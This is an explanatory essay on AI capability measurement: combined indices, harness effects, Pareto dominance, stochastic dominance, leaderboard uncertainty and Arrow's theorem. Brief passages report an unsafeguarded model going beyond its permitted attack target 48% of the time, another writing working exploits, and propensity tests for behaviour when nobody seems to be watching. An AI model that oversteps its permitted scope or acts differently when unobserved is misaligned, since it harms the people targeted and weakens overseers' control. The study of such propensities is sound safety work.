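# Measuring AI capability on several dimensions instead of with a single score

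## What a capability score reports and what it leaves out

A capability score is a number that sums up how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does on a set of tests. Developers quote such scores when they release a system, buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators increasingly want assessments of what AI systems can do. Because the score is a single number (a *scalar score*), it places all systems on a single line from worse to better. The alternative is to compare systems on several *dimensions*, which are qualities that people measure or could measure, such as skill at mathematics, cost per task or reliability. One system may well be ahead of another on some dimensions and behind it on others.

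Two of the strongest AI systems of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had the same overall score but different results on individual tests. Both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, published on 7 September, in which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into one figure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2% with tools allowed, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave each system one attempt, on the same budget, at 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two and Fable 5.1 solved none (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

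| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.3 | 53 | 53 | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | OpenAI |
| Open Erdős problems solved | 2 of 68 | 0 of 68 | Epoch AI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work through a command line) | 59.1% | 52.0% | Artificial Analysis |
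| Average cost per index task | $3.26 | $7.63 | Artificial Analysis |

The first of these differences is probably real, because OpenAI had little reason to invent a loss for its own product. Two problems out of 68 is a small count, but Astra probably didn't solve them by luck. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, including some outside the benchmark's protocol, it solved one of them six times out of six and the other four times out of four. Fable 5.1 had only one try at each problem, so its zero is weaker evidence.

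Astra and Fable 5.1 tie at 53 because their leads on different tests cancel out. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% of the index, so Astra's 7.1-point lead there adds 0.7 points to its total. Fable 5.1 makes up the difference on other tests, including AA-Briefcase, which uses long office projects and counts for 15% of the index, and SciCode, which counts for another 10%. A reader who sees only the two totals cannot tell whether the systems had identical results on all ten tests.

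### From a task to an index

A *task* is one piece of work together with a way of checking it. In AutomationBench-AA, one of the ten tests, each task is a business process that runs across simulated copies of programs such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. When the system finishes, a program inspects the state of the simulated software. It checks objectives, which the system has to make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and which the system must not break.

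The *metric* is the rule that turns those checks into a number. Artificial Analysis scores each task by the share of objectives the system met, or gives it zero if the system broke any guardrail. Astra scores 68.5% under this lenient rule. Under a strict rule, which counts a task only if the system meets every objective and breaks no guardrail, Astra scores 41.6% on the same 657 tasks. The ranking below Astra also seems to change. Artificial Analysis compares Astra with Grok 4.6 (66.7%) and GLM-5.3 (62.2%) under the lenient rule, and with Fable 5.1 (32.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (28.3%) under the strict one. An office whose staff will check and finish the work may care about the lenient figure, but an office that wants to leave the process unattended needs the strict one.

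A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a metric and rules for running the test. The rules can be elaborate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), for example, describes an agent that works on the Erdős problems with a command line, a text editor, computer algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access. The agent must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and a separate program accepts or rejects the result.

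The software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test is called the *harness*, and it can matter as much as the model. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of that test, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a difference about as large as the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra. noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra* reports a larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can find its way in unfamiliar environments. Astra's score rises from 63 to 99 with a change of adapter, the layer of software that connects the model to the test. Results on the same benchmark can also differ between laboratories. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 7.1 points in Artificial Analysis's run and by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table (57.9% against 55.8%).

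Next comes the *average*. The usual one is pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

where pᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is the number of attempts. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times each, so k is 198, and Astra's 59.1% corresponds to 117 successes. A system that solves 39 tasks on every try and never solves the other 27 would get exactly this score. So would one that solves 51 tasks on two tries out of three and the remaining 15 on one try out of three. The first system is dependable on a known set of jobs and the second is dependable on nothing, but pass@1 is the same for both.

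An *index* is a weighted average of benchmark results, at least in Artificial Analysis's case:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a benchmark score on a scale from 0 to 100 and the weights w add up to 1. Some scores need conversion first. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a scale from chess that ranks players by whom they beat, because part of its grading consists of judges comparing two submissions. In the later version 5.0.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. With a weight of 15%, a hundred rating points are then worth three quarters of an index point. Had the company divided by 1,000, they would be worth twice as much, so the conversion acts as a second, less visible set of weights.

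Each of these choices can change the result even if the models stay the same. OpenAI's table still used version 4.1.1 of the index, in which Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.2, with Fable 5.1 again in front. Three days later version 4.3 changed two tests that together carry 15% of the weight, and the two models came out level at 53. There were decent reasons for the revisions. For example, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which the six systems in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6% and 96.0%, so the test does little to distinguish them. Still, the tie is a result from one version of one index. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives scores from Epoch's own index, on which Astra leads by 166 to 164 overall but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

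### Performance, capability and propensity

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues against reading a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark as a measurement of mathematical ability. It compares this to someone with no theory of heat who tries to find out how hot a cup of tea is by dipping in eight indicators, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands. Five of the eight react, so the person concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would set off more indicators, but the figure depends on which indicators the person chose.

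Voudouris and colleagues separate three things that people conflate in everyday talk about AI. *Performance* is what a system did on particular tasks under particular conditions. A *capability* is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. It concerns how the system's chance of success would change as tasks demand more. A *propensity* is a disposition that varies with incentives. It concerns what a system tends to do when, for example, a shortcut is available or nobody seems to be watching. Voudouris and colleagues write both dispositions as a conditional probability, p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π is the relevant features of the situation and θ is the properties of the system. For arithmetic, π might include the number of digits, and for dishonesty it might include signs of oversight. Measuring either disposition requires varying π and recording how the probability changes.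 A single average over whatever tasks were available does not show that change.

Benchmark results are evidence of a capability, but they can overstate or understate it. A system may do well because its training data contained similar questions. It may also have the capability but do badly or not attempt the task. OpenAI reports that Astra without its production safeguards scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks systems to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The version that customers get refuses to write such attacks, so a customer who tested it would record a failure.

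Propensities need separate tests. OpenAI built one in which a system faces a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and that Astra never did. Many capability scores still partly reflect propensity. On AutomationBench-AA, a system that could finish a process but breaks a guardrail along the way scores zero, the same as one that cannot do the work. That may suit a buyer, but it should not satisfy a regulator who wants to know what the system could do in the wrong hands, because the zero hides an ability.

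How much this counts against benchmarks in practice is debatable. If a benchmark's tasks resemble a buyer's own work, the average score predicts reasonably well how the system will do on that work. Voudouris and colleagues accept that such summaries are useful in engineering, and they concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a problem hard for a language model. The measurement they recommend therefore still mostly has to be developed.

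### Capability as a relation

"Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1" and "Astra can solve open mathematical problems" look like plain statements about Astra. Both leave something out.

The first compares systems. On one dimension, the system with the higher result is more capable. On several dimensions, one system can be called more capable without further assumptions only if it *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 dominates the other, so anyone who wants to call one of them more capable has to say how much each dimension counts.

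The second is about a relation between a system and a task. A full version would state the demands of the task (how much of which abilities it takes), the harness, the budget and the success rate that the user requires. In symbols, system s can do task t if

P(s succeeds at t, given harness h and budget b) ≥ r

where r is the required success rate. Epoch AI words its result on the Erdős problems with this care: Astra solved about 3% of them "in this scaffold, at this budget", scaffold being another word for harness. (Voudouris and colleagues would count the harness as part of the system under test. Either bookkeeping works if the tester says which.)

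Whether a system counts as able to do a task can depend on the required success rate, r. In Epoch AI's additional attempts, Astra proved problem 548 once in three tries. Three tries give only a rough estimate, but taken at face value, Astra can do this task if r is one in four and cannot if r is nine in ten. The lower rate may be enough for a mathematician, since Lean rejects the failed proofs and a failure costs only money. A firm that lets a system run its payroll would need a higher rate.

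### The case for one number, and two complaints

A buyer has to choose a model, which means ranking the options, even if only implicitly. Few buyers have the time or skill to weigh ten benchmarks. Artificial Analysis presents its index only as a synthesis that may not suit every use, though the company is confident that no other metric synthesises better. Developers find the index useful too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that both Anthropic and Google cite it.

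People who follow progress over years need a single measure on a stable scale, because a chart of ten shifting benchmarks shows very little. The website Globaia based its chart of the AI race on the Intelligence Index until November 2026, then switched to Epoch AI's index because version 5 of the Intelligence Index re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis (2026) evidently saw the same need, since it launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability on one continuous scale.

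A law that places duties on only some AI systems also needs a threshold that companies can check before release. A company can check whether its system scores above a set number, but a vague standard, such as being worryingly good at several things, is likely to lead to lawsuits. A crude number that everyone can compute may therefore work better as a legal threshold than a subtle judgement on which experts differ.

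Critics of benchmarks often make two complaints together. The first is that a single score loses information. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of models that lists each model's total score and its scores in four categories. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Someone who wants a scientific assistant learns almost nothing useful from the total. The information is lost when the category scores are combined, so this would be true even if no developer had heard of the index.

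The other complaint is that once a score matters to developers, they can train towards its tests. The score then rises faster than the quality it is meant to measure, even if it was a good summary at first. Artificial Analysis increased the share of its index that comes from tests with private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5, and says this is partly to prevent gaming. These precautions do not prove that any laboratory has gamed the index. They also do not recover the information lost in a single score, since a buyer who sees only the total learns no more about a model's science or coding when the questions are secret.

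## Comparing two systems when neither is better at everything

To compare systems on several dimensions at once, write each system's results as a list of scores in a fixed order, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_d), where d is the number of dimensions. All the scores have to run in the same direction, so cost, where less is better, goes in with a minus sign. In symbols, x dominates y if

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every dimension i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one.

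If x is ahead on one dimension and y on another, the two are *incomparable*. The *capability frontier* of a group of systems is the set of members that no other member dominates. Economists and engineers call it the Pareto front.

Dominance is a *partial order*. It is transitive, meaning that if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z, so dominance can't form a cycle. An ordinary ranking is also transitive, but it ranks every pair, whereas a partial order may leave some pairs unranked. Any finite group has at least one system on its frontier. If several systems are on the frontier, any two of them are either incomparable or have exactly the same scores.

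Checking whether one system dominates another doesn't require weighting the dimensions or deciding how to convert an Elo rating into a percentage, because any conversion that keeps higher scores higher gives the same result. Everyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones should agree that the dominating system is better, at least on the listed dimensions.

### Why the frontier grows

On one dimension, the frontier is simply the top scorer. Each further dimension gives a system another chance to be ahead of its rivals somewhere. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) studies this with points scattered at random, which correspond to systems whose scores on different dimensions have nothing to do with each other. For two such systems, the chance that one of them dominates the other is 2/2ᵈ. That is one in two on two dimensions and one in 512 on ten. Among 20 such systems, the frontier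 contains on average 3.6 systems on two dimensions, 7.3 on three and more than 19.6 on ten. (If the number of systems grows quickly enough along with the number of dimensions, some dominated ones remain, even though any particular system is almost certain to be on the frontier.)

A model that is strong on one test is usually strong on others, so the frontier grows more slowly as dimensions are added than it would if scores were random. Dimensions that pull against each other, such as quality and low price, make it grow faster. A new dimension can't push a system off the frontier unless that system had exactly the same scores as another, because any lead it had before remains. But a seller whose product is inferior on every published test can put it on the frontier by adding one test that it happens to win. Being on the frontier of a long list of dimensions is therefore a weak recommendation.

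### A balanced system that no weighting picks

Take three systems with scores out of 100 for research and for writing: A has (90, 30), B has (30, 90) and C has (55, 55). All three are on the frontier, since C is better than A at writing and better than B at research. Now give research a weight w between 0 and 1, and writing the rest:

A: 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w

B: 30w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 60w

C: 55w + 55(1 − w) = 55

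The totals for A and B add up to 120 whatever w is, so the better of the two always has at least 60. C never comes first under any weighting, and it always loses by at least 5 points. Other ways of combining the two scores put it on top:

| Rule | A (90, 30) | B (30, 90) | C (55, 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| 70% research, 30% writing | 72 | 48 | 55 |
| 40% research, 60% writing | 54 | 66 | 55 |
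| Lower of the two scores | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Chance that both steps succeed | 27% | 27% | 30% |

The last row shows how often each system would finish a job that needs both a research step and a writing step to succeed, if the scores are success rates and the two steps succeed or fail independently. C finishes slightly more of these jobs than either specialist. It is also the only option for a user who needs at least 50 on both dimensions.

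The weighted average has a reasonable defense. A user who can buy both A and B and send each step to whichever is better at it will finish 81% of the jobs and has no use for C. Omitting C matters to users who have to choose one system, perhaps because each system needs a security review or because running two is inconvenient.

Even if users set their own weights, C never ranks first. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) formally describes a benchmark that lets users do this. It records an evaluation profile for every model, with one entry per criterion, and users request the weights for comparing models. Somebody who cares mostly about research would get a better answer from such a benchmark than from a fixed index. If C scored (61, 61), it would rank first, but only when the weight on research was between about 48% and 52%.

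### Using the size of the differences

Dominance is even harder to achieve when testers use many data sets and require the better system to at least match the other on every criterion on every data set. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) proposed a less demanding rule that still needs no weights.

Generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) uses two kinds of information. One is order: a list of scores that is at least as good on every criterion is at least as good overall. The other is the size of improvements, on those criteria where sizes mean something. A rise of 20 points on one criterion and 10 on another is at least as large an improvement as a rise of 10 and 5. Now consider every possible *utility function* u, a rule that turns a list of scores into one number for how good it is to some user, and keep those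 that respect both kinds of information. System X dominates system Y in the GSD sense if

average of u over X's results ≥ average of u over Y's results, for every such u.

If some of these functions favour X and others favour Y, there is no verdict.

Suppose systems X and Y are scored on two criteria. X scores (90, 80) on one data set and (50, 50) on another, while Y scores (70, 70) and (60, 55). Plain dominance can't rank them, because X is better on the first data set and worse on the second. But X leads by 20 and 10 points on the first and trails by 10 and 5 on the second. Because its lead is larger than its deficit on both criteria, every user with a qualifying utility function prefers X, and GSD ranks it above Y. If X's 80 were a 72, its lead on the second criterion would be only 2 points, against a deficit of 5. A user who cares mainly about that criterion would then prefer Y, so GSD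 would not rank either system above the other.

A computer can check all the utility functions at once by solving a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the function least favourable to X. If X does at least as well as the other system under that function, X dominates. GSD also has an adjustable threshold, δ, for the smallest difference in utility that counts. Raising δ excludes users to whom some improvement is worth almost nothing, so GSD can rank more pairs of systems.

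GSD can't rank A, B and C above, where each system has only one list of scores. When δ is zero and the size of a difference on each criterion is meaningful, it also can't rank two systems if one averages 40 points ahead on one criterion and half a point behind on another, because some user might care almost only about the second criterion.

Jansen and colleagues tried the method in 2022 on classifiers, small statistical programs that sort cases into groups. The results are dated, but they show how much the extra information can add. They compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets using three criteria: accuracy, the area under the curve (how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones) and the Brier score (the average squared error of its predicted probabilities). Ordinary stochastic dominance, which ignores the size of differences, ranked only 2 of the 28 pairs. GSD identified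 a single best classifier, gradient-boosted trees. Random forests and boosted stumps came next, but GSD could not rank those two against each other at any value of δ. However, in a significance test with a tiny positive δ, boosted trees beat five of their seven rivals, but not random forests or a plain generalized linear model.

The later extension is the GSD-front, the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates in the GSD sense. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, proved that it is never larger than the ordinary frontier. They then compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Because running times depend heavily on the computer, they grouped the times into ordered categories and used only the order. All seven classifiers were on the ordinary frontier. This is unsurprising,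 because a classifier is excluded only if a single rival at least matches it on all 240 results. The GSD-front had three members: random forests, single decision trees and k-nearest neighbours.

In the 2022 experiment, which had no criterion for time, gradient boosting came first and single decision trees came last. In 2024, single decision trees dominated xGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. The data sets and software also differed, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of adding time, but the choice of dimensions probably explains much of the reversal. With GSD, evaluators don't have to choose weights for the criteria, but they still have to choose the criteria.

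*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) also applies the method to language models. It compares human writing with five ways of choosing the next word in a model's output, using 50 prompts, one automatic score and quality ratings from two people. Human text had the highest average on all three measures, but the significance test supported only the weaker conclusion that none of the five methods dominates human text. The test would no longer support even this conclusion if more than one of the 50 prompts came from a different source than the statistics assume. The two raters were also authors of the paper, although they did not know which text was which.

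### When a measured lead counts

The definition of dominance treats scores as exact, but a score depends partly on which tasks the test includes and on random variation between runs. This noise tends to hide dominance. Suppose one system really is slightly better than another on all ten dimensions, and each test has an 80% chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, all ten tests show the better system ahead only 11% of the time. The rest of the time, the two systems usually look incomparable, and the worse one appears on the frontier by chance.

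A measured lead supports the claim that one system is better on a dimension if the lead is larger than chance would plausibly produce and large enough to matter. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, requires the 95% confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero and the difference to be at least 2 percentage points, unless users have a better reason for another margin. Huang's example is two agents (systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools) near the top of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. One solved 79.2% and the other 78.8%, a difference of two tasks.

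The lead needed to show a real difference between two systems depends on how often they disagree. If they run on the same n tasks and get different results on m of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is roughly √m / n. With 500 tasks and 50 disagreements, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so a lead of less than about 2.8 points could easily be luck.

Huang applied the rule to all 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified. Five pairs had a stable winner. One depended on the mix of tasks, since the conclusion changed when every software repository counted equally. The other 39 were too close to call. Some of the five winners may be false leads, since 45 comparisons among ten equally good systems, each with a 5% chance of error, would likely produce about two. When Huang used intervals wide enough to cover all 45 comparisons together, no pair had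 a supported winner.

Huang's result applies to the order at the top of a leaderboard, which is mostly what people quote. It doesn't show that leaderboards in general are noise. The ten agents ranked close together because they were the top ten, and comparing first place with fiftieth would usually be easier. Some of the 39 unresolved comparisons would also stay unresolved however many tasks the testers added, because the true difference may be below 2 points.

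In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached verdicts on many more pairs. They present a leaderboard as a diagram, with an arrow from one model to another only where the evidence supports a lead. The method limits the chance of ever drawing a false arrow, even if testers check the diagram after every run and stop when they like. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it resolved 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after two runs. Rankings from a single run were still unreliable, and 9 of 20 differed from the ranking based on all 20 runs, always because three closely matched models changed places.

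The gap between 41 verdicts and five comes partly from the choice of models and partly from what the two methods measure. Gao and colleagues test which model is better on these particular problems, so the only uncertainty is how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Huang's intervals are wider because they also account for the chance that another sample of tasks would have favoured the other agent. A buyer whose work consists of new tasks needs these wider intervals.

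Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show the effect within one set of results, the answers of 15 models to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They used 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. For each model they counted how many others were significantly better and how many significantly worse, which gives a range of possible ranks. When they treated each model's 570,000 answers as separate pieces of evidence, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample from all the subjects the test could have covered, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The choice of subjects mattered more than the wording of the prompts. On clinical knowledge the models fell into several distinct groups, while on virology almost all were statistically equivalent.

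More questions don't help if the result depends on who grades the answers. Huang reports that on AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when human experts judge, but GPT-4o ranks first when GPT-4o-mini judges. Each row of an agent leaderboard also combines a model with a harness, so even a well-supported lead may be due to the harness.

Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam is well supported, because the exam has so many questions that the sampling error is only about one point for each system. Astra's 7.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is less secure. Repeating the 66 tasks reduces the random variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of tasks, which could be up to 6 points for each system. The Terminal-Bench result alone is too weak to show that neither system is better on every dimension. Astra's much lower cost per task is better evidence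 for that.

To claim that two systems are incomparable, a tester needs good evidence that each one leads on at least one dimension. Showing that one system dominates the other is harder, because the tester must show that it leads on at least one dimension and that any shortfall on the others is too small to matter. Finding no statistically significant difference on those other dimensions is not enough, because a test with very few tasks would miss almost any difference.

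### Choosing from a partial order

A buyer has to choose one system, so a comparison that ends in "no verdict" seems to leave the buyer with the same problem as before. The usual reply is that a partial order narrows the choice, by ruling out any system that another beats on every dimension, and shows which trade-off remains.

GSD cut seven candidates to three in the 2024 experiment and narrowed the field to one in the 2022 experiment. But the ordinary frontier eliminated none in 2024, and it would almost never eliminate any on ten unrelated dimensions. A tester who wants the frontier to help a buyer should use few dimensions and choose them before seeing the results.

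Seeing the trade-off can help even when no candidate can be ruled out. A buyer who prefers A (90, 30) to C (55, 55) gives up 25 points of writing for 35 points of research, and most buyers can say whether that suits them. Huang measures how much the result depends on the weights by calculating how far the mix of tasks would have to shift before a lead disappears. With equal weights, A leads C by 60 to 55, and moving 8.3 percentage points of weight from research to writing removes the lead. A buyer who can't estimate the mix of work that closely shouldn't rely on that lead. If one system is ahead in every group of tasks, no shift can reverse the result.

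Garces Arias and colleagues argue that the GSD-front is the smallest set of candidates anyone can reach without making assumptions about weights. If so, going from three candidates to one always takes a judgement about what matters, and a published total also contains such a judgement, made by whoever set the weights. That seems right up to a point, but someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions can probably accept a competent stranger's weights. A hospital or a bank has more reason to set its own. It may also find minimum requirements easier to state than weights. For example, requiring at least 50 on both dimensions selects C.

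A single buyer can choose between the systems by deciding how much a point on each dimension matters. A committee whose members disagree about that has to combine several rankings into one, and Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for doing this can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

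## What happens when several rankings are merged into one

*Aggregation* is any rule that turns several scores or rankings into one. Anyone who builds a leaderboard from more than one test needs such a rule. Two people can start from the same scores, give every test the same weight and still name different winners if they combine the scores differently.

Suppose system A scores 90 for research and 10 for writing, and system B scores 60 and 35. The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The *geometric mean* of two scores is the square root of their product.

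Arithmetic: A = (90 + 10) / 2 = 50, B = (60 + 35) / 2 = 47.5

Geometric: A = √(90 × 10) = 30, B = √(60 × 35) ≈ 45.8

A ranks first by arithmetic mean and B by geometric mean. In an arithmetic mean, a point gained on one test makes up for a point lost on another, while in a geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. A's research score is 1.5 times B's, but B's writing score is 3.5 times A's, so B has the higher geometric mean.

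A system with one serious weakness has a low geometric mean, and a zero on any test makes the mean zero. The geometric mean therefore suits a buyer whose work needs every skill. It also gives very hard tests a lot of influence, because a rise from 1% to 2% on one of them improves the mean as much as a rise from 45% to 90% on an easier test.

### What a mean assumes about units

Both means depend on how testers express the scores. The table shows what happens to A and B if the testers change only the scale for writing.

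| Writing scale | A | B | Higher arithmetic mean | Higher geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | (90, 10) | (60, 35) | A, 50 to 47.5 | B, 45.8 to 30 |
| Every score doubled | (90, 20) | (60, 70) | B, 65 to 55 | B, 64.8 to 42.4 |
| Every score raised by 50 | (90, 60) | (60, 85) | A, 75 to 72.5 | A, 73.5 to 71.4 |

Doubling the writing scores changes the winner under the arithmetic mean, and adding 50 to them changes the winner under the geometric mean. An arithmetic mean therefore needs a justified choice of unit for each test, and a geometric mean needs a justified choice of zero. Elo ratings, such as those for AA-Briefcase, have no natural zero. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 points from the AA-Briefcase ratings, which normally doesn't change the order of models in an arithmetic mean but could change the winner in a geometric mean.

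If every test reports the share of tasks that a system completed, the units are less arbitrary. A weighted arithmetic mean of these shares is then the chance that the system completes a task drawn at random from the benchmark's mix. The mean still counts every completed task in a test as equally valuable.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. A test score stands in for what the test measures, which stands in for what people care about. Even if both connections are loose, they can support a claim about order. For example, someone who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four. The scores don't justify concluding that the first person is 50% better unless both connections are almost exact.

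The essay adds that the value of a point can vary along the scale. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent, while for scientific breakthroughs even a low success rate could be transformative. Elo ratings have a meaningful unit, since a given gap always corresponds to the same odds of winning, but a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests isn't a thousand times better at coding. Epoch AI's index uses an S-shaped curve to convert benchmark scores into capability units, so that a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves fit the data about as well, so the size of the units depends partly on the choice of curve.

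If only the order of scores means anything, testers could stretch the scale of any test as long as higher scores stayed higher. When each of two systems beats the other on some test, testers could then give either one the higher mean by choosing how to stretch the scales. The mean would be a safe way to rank them only if one system did at least as well on every test, and then the ranking would be clear without it. This objection is too strong for many buyers. A firm that wants invoices processed, for example, can put a price on a processed invoice without any theory of how capability relates to scores. The objection is stronger against claims about general progress, where no such price exists.

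### Treating tests as voters

One response is to ignore the size of the differences and treat each test's ranking of the systems as a ballot. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) collects eight rules for combining these ballots from the theory of elections. *Plurality* counts how many tests each system wins. The *Borda* rule gives a system points for its place on each test, which amounts to averaging its ranks. The *Copeland* rule counts the rivals that a system beats on a majority of tests and subtracts the number that beat it.

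Researchers re-ranked the entries on two sets of language-understanding tests, GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE. On GLUE, five voting rules put the same system first out of 30 as the arithmetic mean did. On SuperGLUE, three of the five put a different system first out of 22. The human baseline rose by as many as 13 places on GLUE, partly because people did best on several of its tasks and plurality counts only first places. Some rules also barely distinguish the systems. Plurality, for example, left 25 of the 30 GLUE entries tied.

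The simplest use of votes is *pairwise majority*, which puts one model above another if more criteria favour it. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied it to HELM, an evaluation framework that records several measurements for each model. Their data cover 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. On formal logic, three of the models rank as follows, with shorter times and shorter answers counting as better:

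| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 byte) |
| Second | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 seconds) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| Third | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49 seconds) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore loses to another on two of the three criteria, so no single ranking is consistent with all three results. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their members' preferences, call this a Condorcet cycle.

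The example also shows that ignoring the size of differences can produce a result few users would accept. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because its answers arrive 0.08 seconds sooner and are 0.17 bytes shorter, although it is 25 percentage points less accurate.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched for them, and each subject had more than 1,500 possible trios of models in which one could turn up. They also tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of criteria on every subject. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of these cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The figure fell to 80.8% for combinations of one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. So although most subjects have cycles, a small group of models chosen in advance usually doesn't contain one.

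Averaging ranks avoids cycles because it gives each model a single number to sort by. But the order of two models can then depend on a third. On high-school world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average place on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on time but not GPT-3.5. Claude fell to fifth, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although none of its own results had changed. Adding one model caused reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects. HELM's own summary figure, the average share of other models that a model beats, gives the same order as averaging ranks, so it has the same problem.

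These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't show which system anyone should use today. But cycles and reversals depend only on the pattern of the rankings, and rankings of newer models can have the same patterns.

### Arrow's theorem in benchmark terms

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these failures extend beyond majority voting and average ranks. No rule that turns two or more rankings of at least three options into a single ranking can meet all five of the following conditions.

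| Condition | For a benchmark | A rule that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any combination of rankings that the criteria might produce | Majority voting restricted to cases where the rankings fit certain patterns |
| Social ordering | The result ranks every pair of models, ties allowed, and contains no cycles | Pairwise majority |
| Weak Pareto | If every criterion puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking | A fixed alphabetical list |
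| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two models depends only on how each criterion orders those two | Average rank |
| Non-dictatorship | No single criterion always decides the order | Ranking by accuracy alone |

The reason is easiest to see with three criteria and a rule that treats all criteria alike and all models alike. In the formal logic example, the criteria split two to one on every pair of models. If the order of a pair can depend only on that split, the rule must treat all three pairs the same way. Following the majority on each pair gives a cycle, and following the minority gives the same cycle in reverse.

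Calling every two-to-one split a tie instead leads to a contradiction. Suppose two criteria rank the models X, Y, Z and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. X and Y then each tie with Z, so they should tie with each other. But all three criteria put X above Y, so weak Pareto requires X to finish higher. Arrow showed that treating the criteria or the models unequally doesn't help either, unless one criterion decides everything.

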